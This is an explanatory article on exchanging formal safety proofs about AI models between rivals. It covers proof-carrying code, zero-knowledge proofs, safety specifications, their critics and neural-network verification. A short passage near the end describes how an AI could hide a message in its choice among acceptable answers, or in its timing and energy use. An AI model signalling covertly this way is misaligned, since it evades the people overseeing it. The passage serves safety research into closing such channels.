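# Exchanging formal safety proofs instead of disclosing AI models

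## Why developers might exchange proofs rather than models

A formal safety proof for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system has some precisely stated property, written so that a computer program can check every step. Companies or governments that do not trust one another could exchange such proofs about their own AI systems while keeping the systems themselves secret. This arrangement is so far a proposal. It draws on cryptography and on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. It is also part of a wider effort to assure outsiders about AI systems without giving them unrestricted access. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about that effort, lists zero-knowledge proofs and formal verification alongside confidential computing, recomputation and analog sensors.

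A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. A regulator, customer or foreign government could ask for the weights and study them to check whether the model is safe, but anyone who has the weights can also run and copy the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, points out that the weights amount to a single computer file, and that access to this file is functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. Giving an inspector the weights therefore hands over the model itself, whereas a weapons inspector can visit a reactor without acquiring it.

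A company that shares its model's weights risks a commercial loss. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security of AI systems, describes the weights as the end product of a developer's entire investment. For a state, according to the same agenda, an adversary with stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage and make a race between countries worse. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards and pass on an unconstrained version. The agenda is concerned with theft, but a rival that receives the weights under an agreement can do all the same things with them, and each further copy gives thieves another target. Sharing the weights with only a small group does not offer much protection either. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) note in *Provably safe systems* that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, its weights leaked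 within a week.

### What a proof is, and what cryptography adds

An exchange has two roles. The prover makes a claim and supplies the proof, and the verifier receives the proof and checks it. The claim has to take the form of a specification, a precise mathematical statement of the property the system must have. For a network, write W for the weights and f_W(x) for the output that the network gives on input x. If X is the set of inputs the parties care about, and S(x, y) means that y is an acceptable answer to x, the simplest kind of specification reads:

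∀x ∈ X: S(x, f_W(x))

In words, the network gives an acceptable answer to every input in X. A formal proof of this is a list of formulas that ends with the specification, in which each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a program that checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof. The checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. With a sound checker, the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover's honesty or competence.

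Finding a proof requires a search, whereas checking one is mechanical. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. With two possible symbols, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n. Tegmark and Omohundro use this to explain why it helps to break a theorem into parts. Searching separately for two proofs of length n involves 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates, while searching for a single proof of twice the length involves 2²ⁿ. At n = 20, that is about two million candidates against about a trillion. Checking a proof does not involve this exponential growth. The checker for Metamath, a system for machine-checked mathematics, is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

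The prover therefore does the hard work of finding the proof, and can do it in advance and by any means. Tegmark and Omohundro expect a powerful AI to do the searching. Nobody would have to trust that AI or follow its proof, because people need to understand only the specification and the checker. However, checking time is proportional to the proof's length, so checking can still be slow when the proof has to cover billions of weights.

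Cryptography supplies two further tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a short fingerprint of a secret, which a developer computes from the model's weights and publishes. Nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint, and the developer cannot later claim that it came from different weights. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret.

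A textbook example shows how the second tool works. A prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. The verifier holds them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A prover who sees a difference always answers correctly. One who sees none has to guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. A cheat can therefore succeed, but the parties can make the chance negligible by adding rounds, so soundness is probabilistic. The verifier never learns which ball is which. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have recently applied methods of this kind to the outputs of large language models.

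### Three claims that go by the name of proof

An accepted proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and people in this field use "prove" and "verify" for statements of very different strength.

The most demanding safety claim is that a property holds for every input. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fairly modest example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This claim covers every order a customer could submit, including orders designed to evade its safeguards.

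A test score shows how a model answered the questions in the test, but not how it would answer others. This limit applies even when the model can be tested without being disclosed. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of such testing by OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy tools, with the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic provided a model, and the institute provided evaluation code and a set of biology questions. Both went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, so that neither side could see what the other had provided. The evaluation took under two hours. The trial was only a rehearsal of the secrecy, because the model, GPT-2, and the questions were already public.

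Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) can receive about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of only ten tokens each. A test score can still support a statistical claim. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as road conditions stay the same. That condition fails when an adversary picks the inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

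The remaining claim is that a given output came from a given model. A cryptographic proof of this is called a proof of inference. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, produces such proofs for a model with 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the provider commits to the weights once, in about 39 minutes, and then attaches a proof to each reply. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 MB and the recipient can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much work per graphics processor as running the model. A valid proof rules out a swapped model or an altered reply, but it does not show that the reply is safe, so a reply with instructions for building a weapon could have an equally valid proof.

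### Proof-carrying code

The idea of sending a proof along with a program goes back to work on operating systems. The kernel, the core of an operating system, can run small programs from outside users directly in its own memory for speed. One example is a packet filter, which picks out the network traffic that an application needs. A faulty or malicious program running there can damage everything else on the machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed a method called proof-carrying code. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. An untrusted supplier sends machine code with a formal proof that the code respects the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the code.

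In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with a two-word entry for each user. The first word is a tag, and the second is a data word that the user may overwrite only if the tag is not zero. The user's program finds the address of its entry in a register, r0. The policy includes a precondition, which lists what the program may assume. Here, the program may assume that it can read the tag at r0 and the data word at r0 + 8, and that it can also write to r0 + 8 if the tag is not zero.

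Now take a program of four instructions that loads the tag into register r1, skips the next instruction if r1 is zero, writes to r0 + 8, and returns. A procedure called a verification-condition generator goes through it from the last instruction to the first and collects what must be true for the rest of the program to be safe:

- Return: nothing.
- Write to r0 + 8: writing there is allowed.
- Skip the write if r1 is zero: if r1 is not zero, writing to r0 + 8 is allowed.
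- Load the tag from r0 into r1: reading r0 is allowed, and if the tag is not zero, writing to r0 + 8 is allowed.

The last line is the condition for the whole program. It follows directly from the precondition, and the written-out derivation is the safety proof. The proof covers every value of the tag and all possible memory contents, without anyone having to run the program. If the program lacked the skip, the condition would be that writing to r0 + 8 is always allowed. The precondition does not imply that, so the supplier could not produce a proof.

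The method needs no signatures or trusted third party. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check almost always fails, and if it passes, the altered program still respects the policy. Necula and Lee's packet filters took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check, and after that single check they ran without further safety checks. In a 1997 follow-up, *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula reported that they ran at ten times the speed of equivalent filters in the Berkeley Packet Filter, which interprets a restricted safe language.

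Necula and Lee considered producing the proofs the main practical difficulty, even though they had fully automated it for their small filters. Necula thought general program verification was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size, and he put more hope in compilers that generate a proof while they translate the code. Early systems also built a programming language's typing rules into the logic, so the receiver had to accept those rules without proof. Appel and Felty (1999) reduced this reliance on trust by showing how a supplier could choose a language, prove its typing rules as lemmas in higher-order logic, and use those lemmas to prove a particular program safe.

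### From kernels to advanced AI

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro, of the research group Beneficial AI Research, extended proof-carrying code to artificial general intelligence, their term for AI that could come to surpass the best humans in most areas. They start from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They argue that anyone who wants certainty that an AI never does a particular thing should therefore write that requirement formally and refuse to run any version without a proof that it complies. They want hardware to enforce this, so that powerful chips would run only code that carries a valid proof.

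They also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough, because evaluations can reveal problems but never prove that there are none. Their second argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that, since computers have a finite number of states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find out how.

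Failing to find a proof does not establish that a system is unsafe. The theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but for a finite machine that proof may amount to a list of every state the machine can be in, which nobody could write down or check. In an October 2023 review, the blog Bayesian Investor made the related objection that the inference holds only if the parties demand exactly the properties they need and have unlimited computing power for the search. A safe system might lack a proof because the parties demanded unnecessary properties, and a proof that covers too few properties does not ensure safety. The reviewer also pointed out that training a new network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it, on hardware that should run only proven software. Even so, the reviewer gave the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing the risk if the world coordinated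 to require it, but found it hard to see how such coordination would come about.

These objections count against the claim that proof is the only path to safety. Exchanging proofs relies on the weaker claim that a proof, where one exists, gives the verifier the same assurance no matter who supplied it.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to the US Food and Drug Administration. A company would prove that its AI meets a regulator's safety standard, and the hardware would enforce that standard. They mention zero-knowledge proofs as one of several things such hardware could check, and as a way to guarantee which information a system reveals, but they do not apply the idea to rivals. Dalrymple and colleagues come closer. In their framework, a tool called the verifier certifies that a system meets a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world. They name coordination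 among several parties as a benefit, because everyone could audit the specification and the certificates would require little trust. They compare this with nuclear treaties, whose ratification depended largely on each side's ability to verify that the others were not using their nuclear activities for military ends. Their short passage on benefits gives no procedure for an exchange and does not explain how a party could check a certificate about a system it is not allowed to see.

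### Why an ordinary proof gives the model away

That omission matters because proof-carrying code does not hide the program from the receiver. Necula's receiver needs the code to recompute the verification condition and confirm that the enclosed proof proves the right statement. For a neural network, the equivalent of the code is the weights. The specification given earlier is a statement about f_W, so the statement to be proved includes the weights W. An ordinary proof traces what the weights do to the inputs, layer by layer, and a checker without them cannot verify that each line follows from the last. A developer who sends an ordinary proof in a form the other side can check therefore has to disclose the network.

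A developer can use cryptography to keep its model's weights secret. It publishes a commitment c to the weights, then proves in zero knowledge that it has weights W and a formal proof p such that W matches c and the checker accepts p as a proof of the specification for W. The verifier learns only that the committed weights meet the specification.

Developers could instead prove something about an object other than the network. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify easily. They expect AI to help rewrite what the networks have learned as ordinary software. They also suggest that even an inscrutable AI could supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Neither route fully avoids the problem of disclosure. If the rewritten software contains everything valuable that the network had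 learned, its owner will be as reluctant to hand it over as to hand over the weights.

Not every cryptographic proof keeps the model secret. *Sable* (2026) presents a system for proofs of inference whose main proof is not zero-knowledge, because it reveals some values from the model's computation to the verifier. The paper estimates that about 20,000 such proofs on the same committed weights would leak the weights, so it presents the system as a tool for auditing models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but leaves the model's architecture visible, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports.

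### The steps of an exchange

With these pieces, an exchange between two developers or two governments would go roughly as follows.

1. The parties agree on the specification, and on the logic and the checker they will use. The specification is open to all of them, as the safety policy was in proof-carrying code. A flawless proof of a property that has little to do with safety is worth little, so most of the argument between the parties belongs here.

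2. Each developer commits to its model by publishing a fingerprint of the weights. For FlashProve's test model the commitment is a file of 6.5 MB. It binds the developer only for models whose existence it has declared. A second model that the developer keeps quiet about has no fingerprint.

3. The developer produces the proof, in private and with whatever tools it likes. If the proof is about the weights and the weights are to stay secret, this step includes the zero-knowledge layer.

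4. The other party checks the proof with a checker that it trusts. FlashProve comes with two: a fast one in C++ for daily use and a slow reference version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They agreed on every test proof, which is useful evidence about the fast one, though the developers have not formally proved it correct.

5. The parties tie the proof to the model in use. A proof about the committed weights leaves open which weights a company's servers are actually running, and a proof of inference for the replies can close that gap. Infobae lists among Anthropic's suggested uses for FlashProve that it could support regulators who require companies to serve only approved models. When a developer retrains the model, the weights change, the old commitment no longer fits, and the new version needs a commitment and a safety proof of its own.

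## Stating safety as something that can be proved

Before anyone can prove that an AI system is "safe", someone must replace that word with conditions that a proof checker can work with. These conditions can cover the system's outputs alone or the effects of those outputs on the world.

A condition on outputs is simpler. If the same outputs are acceptable for every input, the specification introduced earlier becomes:

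∀x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ S

Here f is the network with its weights fixed, X is again the set of relevant inputs, and S is now the set of safe outputs. For a network that controls an insulin pump, X could contain all possible sensor readings and S all doses below some limit. The patient does not appear in the formula, so the proof does not show that doses below the limit are safe. It relies on doctors having decided that beforehand.

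A condition on consequences also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to what the system does:

P_M(f breaks R) ≤ e

Running f inside the world model M produces histories of what the system observed, what it did and what happened next, and M determines how probable each history is. R is a rule that each history either keeps or breaks, such as "the patient's blood sugar never falls below a given level". The number e is the highest probability of breaking R that the parties accept. If M leaves some things open and so allows several probability distributions, the inequality must hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, although people often care about outcomes.

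### From stable outputs to honesty

Stability is among the easiest safety properties to write down. An image classifier should not change its answer because someone altered a few pixels slightly. For one particular image x₀, the condition is:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ d: label(x) = label(x₀)

The distance ‖x − x₀‖ is the largest change to any single pixel, d is the largest change that should make no difference, and label(x) is the class that the network assigns to x. The parties still have to choose the images and the value of d. Text is harder because simple distances between texts do not reflect differences in meaning. For example, inserting "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse a request. A network can also be stable but wrong if it gives x₀ and everything near it the same wrong label.

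Now suppose that an assistant has a password k in its instructions and must not reveal it. A ban on outputs that contain k is easy to write, but an assistant could comply and still spell the password backwards. A better condition compares two runs of the system:

for all x, k and k′: f(x, k) = f(x, k′)

If changing the password never changes the output, the output carries no information about it. That requirement is too strict for an assistant that has to check passwords, since it must respond differently when a user enters the right one. The parties would then have to specify how much may leak. If the secret is something the network learned in training, such as a patient's record, there is no separate k to vary, and the specification would have to compare the network with one that had never seen the record.

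Some AI systems act by calling tools, which are other programs such as a web browser or a payment service. If F is the set of forbidden calls and a₁, a₂, a₃, … are the calls the system makes, the condition is that no aₜ is in F. To forbid particular tools, the parties only have to list them. Forbidding an effect is harder, because a system can often bring about the same effect with permitted tools. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay critical of the approach, asked how anyone would specify that a program never sends a series of ordinary-looking requests that triggers a bug in some database server on the internet. The specification would have to cover every server the program could reach, including bugs that nobody has found yet.

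"The model cannot help anyone build a weapon" is a condition on consequences. Whether a reply helped depends on what the recipient would have managed without it. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm based on this comparison. Their world model assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and includes a default utility, the level people would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

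Suppose a chatbot gives an attacker a missing step in a recipe, and an attack follows. Let an attack have utility 0 and no attack, which is also the default, have utility 1. The reply caused harm if a refusal would have prevented the attack, but by this simplified definition it did no harm if the attacker would have found the step in a library the same afternoon and attacked anyway. Whether the reply counts as harmful therefore depends on what M contains about the attacker's other options, which the developer does not know. Dalrymple and colleagues offer the definition only as a starting point and describe applying it in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

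Deception is even harder to specify. A lie is roughly a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a ban on lying needs a definition of what a network believes and a reliable way to read those beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this difficult for black-box models. The specification would also need a way to translate free text into definite claims, and it would miss deception by true statements, such as a real photograph with a misleading caption.

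Developers can replace a concept they cannot define with a proxy that they can measure. They could train a second network g to score text for danger and try to prove that g(f(x)) stays below some threshold for every x. This statement is formal, but proving it shows that the model is safe only to the extent that g measures danger accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the proxy, which is known as Goodhart's law. If a developer trains a model until it passes g, the training rewards dangerous text that g fails to recognise as well as harmless text.

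### The guaranteed-safe framework

Dalrymple and colleagues combine a world model, a specification and a verification tool into a framework called guaranteed safe AI. In their formal definition, the AI system is a policy π, a possibly randomized rule that chooses each action based on past observations and actions. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verification tool V computes or estimates that number, and the system meets the definition if the result lies in a permitted range.

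For example, let ψ(π, m) be the highest probability of breaking rule R that m allows, and let the permitted range run from 0 to 0.001. If V establishes that the value lies between 0 and 0.0004, the system passes. If V can establish only that it lies between 0 and 0.02, the system fails, even if the true value is within the permitted range.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty does not come with probabilities. Nobody can say how likely a given operator is to ignore an alarm, so m can allow the operator either to ignore it or to respond, and V has to check the specification in both cases. This lets people keep the model readable without predicting human behaviour in detail.

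Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of the framework by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
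| Verification (0 to 10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: an estimate that would converge on the truth if the tool ran forever | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

Stronger specifications tend to rely on weaker world models. A ban on a named tool needs no world model, so it reaches level 5 for its world model but only level 3 for its specification. A ban on helping with weapons is a much more ambitious specification, but it would need a model of people and materials, which would reach about level 3 at best.

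For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues require at least level 8 in verification, where the tool also reports how much it has not yet covered. This matters between rivals because, if an estimate only converges in the long run, a developer could stop the calculation before it reaches the failures. A black-box simulator would also be a poor world model for an exchange, because the other side would have to trust a second network that it cannot understand.

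### The objection that proofs are about models

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. A proof can show what follows from a model of the world, but the serious threats from AI involve bodies, minds and societies, for which nobody has an adequate model.

Dickson's example of what verification achieves is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

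Dickson then considers a proof that a given DNA sequence is harmless. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person requires simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. A simulation also needs a starting state. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson adds that someone modelling the effects of disinformation would not even know whose minds to model, because a chatbot's reply could end up in a speech or in an email to anyone.

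Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but he doubts that it will soon help with models and specifications, which he considers harder. He also notes that the framework's defenders expect powerful adversaries, which makes rough approximations even less adequate.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, drawing on experience with software testing. Using a world model and a specification moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spend that time asking directly which harms they fear and why those harms would or would not occur.

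### How far the replies reach

Dickson thinks the defenders are promising a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can include probabilities of harm. That is correct, since the limit e does not have to be zero, but it does not answer the main objection. The probability comes from the model M, and if M is bad, a limit of 1% can be as wrong as 0%.

Ammann, a co-author of the framework, responds to the main objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) by arguing that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45, and it may be enough for a safety proof. Researchers in formal methods call such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen, and possibly more. It doesn't require measuring the starting state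 completely, because it can leave unmeasured quantities unspecified.

In her example, one would show that a virus cannot infect people by checking whether any viral protein could pair with a protein on the surface of human cells and let the virus in. Each check would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres, so there would be no need to simulate a body. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus is harmless. The test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

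This answers the claim that only a full simulation will do, but it does not show that the over-approximation is sound. It is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete and the predictions about each pair never miss a real entry route. The test also covers only one way of doing harm. It would miss a toxin, a crop disease, or Dickson's example of DNA inserted directly into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Ammann concedes that the wider screening system she builds on this test is too hard for current capabilities. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration.

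Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making the guarantee account for uncertainty about the model of the world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved to follow the rule in the model will follow it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. The value of ε comes from judgement or experiment, and an adversary who looks for the model's errors can make them far more frequent than they were in testing.

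Ammann addresses the problem of time by proving safety only for the next few steps. This is enough because an advanced controller runs the system only while a simpler backup could still return it to safety, and the backup takes over before that becomes impossible. The approach suits a power grid or a vehicle, which has safe states to return to, but not a chatbot, because a backup cannot take back dangerous information that a user has already read.

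Omohundro avoids the modelling problem by proving a narrower claim. In his comments on Dickson's essay, he writes that he and Tegmark never proposed to calculate which DNA is dangerous. A biosafety board would decide that and cryptographically sign the safe sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesis machine makes only signed ones. This is a condition on outputs, with S as the set of signed sequences. Proving it requires a model of the machine and of how someone might tamper with it, but not a model of the body. If the board signed a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine could still make it, even if the proof were correct.

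One reader accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also mention synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. But their paper also describes an AI that would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection applies to that broader proposal but not to the one about synthesisers.

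Omohundro also argued that engineers build safe bridges by following design rules, so an AI could prove that its bridge design follows those rules. Another commenter answered that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still bring it down. Omohundro accepted that today's rules would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. This matters especially in an exchange, where the party that supplies the proof may also be the adversary.

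Ammann herself does not think the framework is promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for scientifically well-understood areas, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds fairly objects that advocates retreat to such closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but cite the dangers of general AI when they argue for the work's importance. Dickson's argument does not rule out conditions on outputs, and it may not hold for some well-understood physical systems. But none of these replies provides the missing model for weapons advice or deception in open conversation.

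### True proofs of worthless statements

A proof can be correct and the statement can still be empty. Suppose that A(x) means "x is a request for help with a weapon" and the specification reads:

∀x ∈ X: if A(x), then f(x) is a refusal

If the developer defines A so narrowly that no input satisfies it, the statement is true of every network, including dangerous ones. If the assumptions of the world model M contradict each other, no probability distribution satisfies them, so "the inequality holds for all distributions that M allows" is also true for any system and any e. A network that gives the same refusal to every request passes the conditions on stability, passwords and tools, so a developer could prove all of these properties for a model that nobody would use.

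The parties can guard against this by demanding more evidence. The developer can prove that A applies to an agreed set of sample requests and that at least one distribution satisfies the world model. The parties can also deliberately build a system that misbehaves and confirm that it fails the specification.

Omissions are harder to detect, because a list of harms doesn't show which ones its authors forgot. Proofs about ordinary software can also leave things out. *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents helped to prove correct in Lean. Someone then used the AI model Claude to test it on unusual inputs and found two bugs after 105 million runs, both in code that the proof did not cover. Compression is also easy to specify, since everyone agrees that unpacking a file should return the original.

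A specification can also leave too much freedom. If an AI may choose among 1,024 acceptable designs, its choice can carry a hidden ten-bit message (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the acceptable answer is unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter on her post pointed out that the AI could still signal through how long it takes or how much energy it uses, which a specification of its answers doesn't cover.

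### A specification agreed between rivals

Rivals have reason to exploit these gaps. A developer knows its own model best and could propose a specification that leaves out what the model does badly. Its counterpart would want a specification that is easy for its own model to meet and hard for the other. Each side should therefore look for behaviour that satisfies the draft but that it would refuse to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by generating cases in which two candidate specifications lead to different verdicts, which would give negotiators concrete examples to argue about. The choice of who should write the final text is political as well as technical.

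Openness makes this scrutiny possible, but some specifications are dangerous to publish. A list of DNA sequences that a synthesiser must refuse is also a catalogue of pathogens. A test precise enough to tell a working weapon recipe from a faulty one is worse, because an attacker can generate candidates and keep those that the test flags. A published list would also show an adversary which dangers it misses, and if governments exchanged such lists, they could reveal what each side's weapons experts know.

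A list of permitted items gives away much less. Omohundro's signed sequences are all harmless, and an unsigned sequence may be dangerous or just unreviewed. Such a list works for a machine with a limited range of products, but no one can list every acceptable reply of a chatbot. The parties could instead ban a broad area, such as all detailed advice on growing viruses, so that its wording does not single out the dangerous part, but they would lose legitimate uses, as in Ammann's test for viruses.

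A government could also keep its list secret, publish a commitment to it, and ask for a proof that the other side's model meets the committed specification. The developer would then have to prove a statement it cannot read. A sealed computer could do this work for both sides, much as the secure enclave in the OpenMined trial was designed to keep test questions from the developer. Even then, the developer could not check that the hidden specification is reasonable. If the developer instead wrote the specification and kept it hidden, the government could not check that it isn't empty.

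## Proving a property from a network's weights

Existing verification tools can prove conditions on a network's outputs directly from its weights. Such a tool analyzes a set of inputs together and calculates limits on the network's values that hold for every input in the set. If every output within these limits is in the safe set S, the specification holds.

### Bounding, relaxing and splitting

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and then applies a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that both lie between 0 and 1:

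h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Its weights are the 1s and −1s that multiply the variables. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. This is true because y is the distance between the two inputs, but a tool has to derive the bound from the weights.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for each neuron in turn. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, the tool multiplies positive weights by the upper limits of their inputs and negative weights by the lower limits. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 2. The proof attempt fails because 2 is more than 1.5, although no input breaks the specification. The range for y is too wide because the method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately. They cannot both equal 1, since h₁ = 1 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while h₂ = 1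 requires the opposite.

One remedy is to split the inputs into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x₂ ≥ x₁, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

A linear relaxation gives the same result without splitting. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

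ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the tool adds these bounds, the inputs cancel, leaving y ≤ 1. The lines are approximations, but unlike the intervals, they include how each neuron depends on the inputs.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes a family of methods called CROWN that does this for whole networks. For the lower limit of a ReLU, any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 is valid, and the variant α-CROWN adjusts λ for each neuron to get the tightest result. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tried replacing some of the linear bounds with plain intervals to save memory, and found that this lost precision quickly as networks got deeper. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the final bounds barely changed with two layers,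 but moved by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

Linear relaxation can also be too loose to prove a true specification. The small network satisfies y ≤ x₁ + x₂, for example, but when both inputs are 0, this requires y ≤ 0, and the two lines give only y ≤ 1. Splitting into two cases proves the specification. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most x₁ + x₂ because x₂ is not negative. The other case works the same way.

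Modern tools therefore combine the methods in a procedure called branch and bound. The tool calculates bounds, and if they do not settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each. It can split input ranges, or split on whether the sum entering a particular ReLU is positive or negative. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the leading tool, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cases at once. The procedure ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

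### How the number of cases grows

A larger network can be made by putting n copies of the small one side by side, each with its own two inputs. Proving that the sum of all the outputs is at most the sum of all the inputs requires a split for every copy, because a copy without one can add as much as 1 to the calculated output even when all the inputs are 0. A tool that treats the network as a whole and splits only on signs ends up with 2ⁿ cases, or about a billion for 30 copies. Someone who noticed that the copies do not interact could prove the claim for each one separately, with 2n cases in total, so understanding a network can make a proof much shorter.

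In the 2017 paper that introduced the verification tool Reluplex, Katz and colleagues showed that this kind of growth is probably unavoidable in general. They proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, even for simple limits on inputs and outputs. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

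In outline, the translation turns each variable into an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, s = a + b + (1 − c) is the number of its three parts that are true, and 1 − ReLU(1 − s) equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. The network also computes a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable. For inputs between 0 and 1, this is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so the specification can exclude fractions. The claim "no permitted input makes every clause true" then holds for the network exactly when the 3-SAT problem has no solution.

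A method that quickly settled every claim about every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, and with it every other problem in the class called NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The result also affects the length of proofs. A developer can show that a network is unsafe with a single bad input, which anyone can check by running the network. Showing that no bad input exists may take a much longer proof. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that guaranteeing short proofs of safety for all safe networks would amount to proving NP = coNP, which is a major open problem and may well be false. If it is false, some safe networks have no short proof of the ordinary kind. Even an extremely capable AI that could find proofs people would miss could not produce short ones for those networks.

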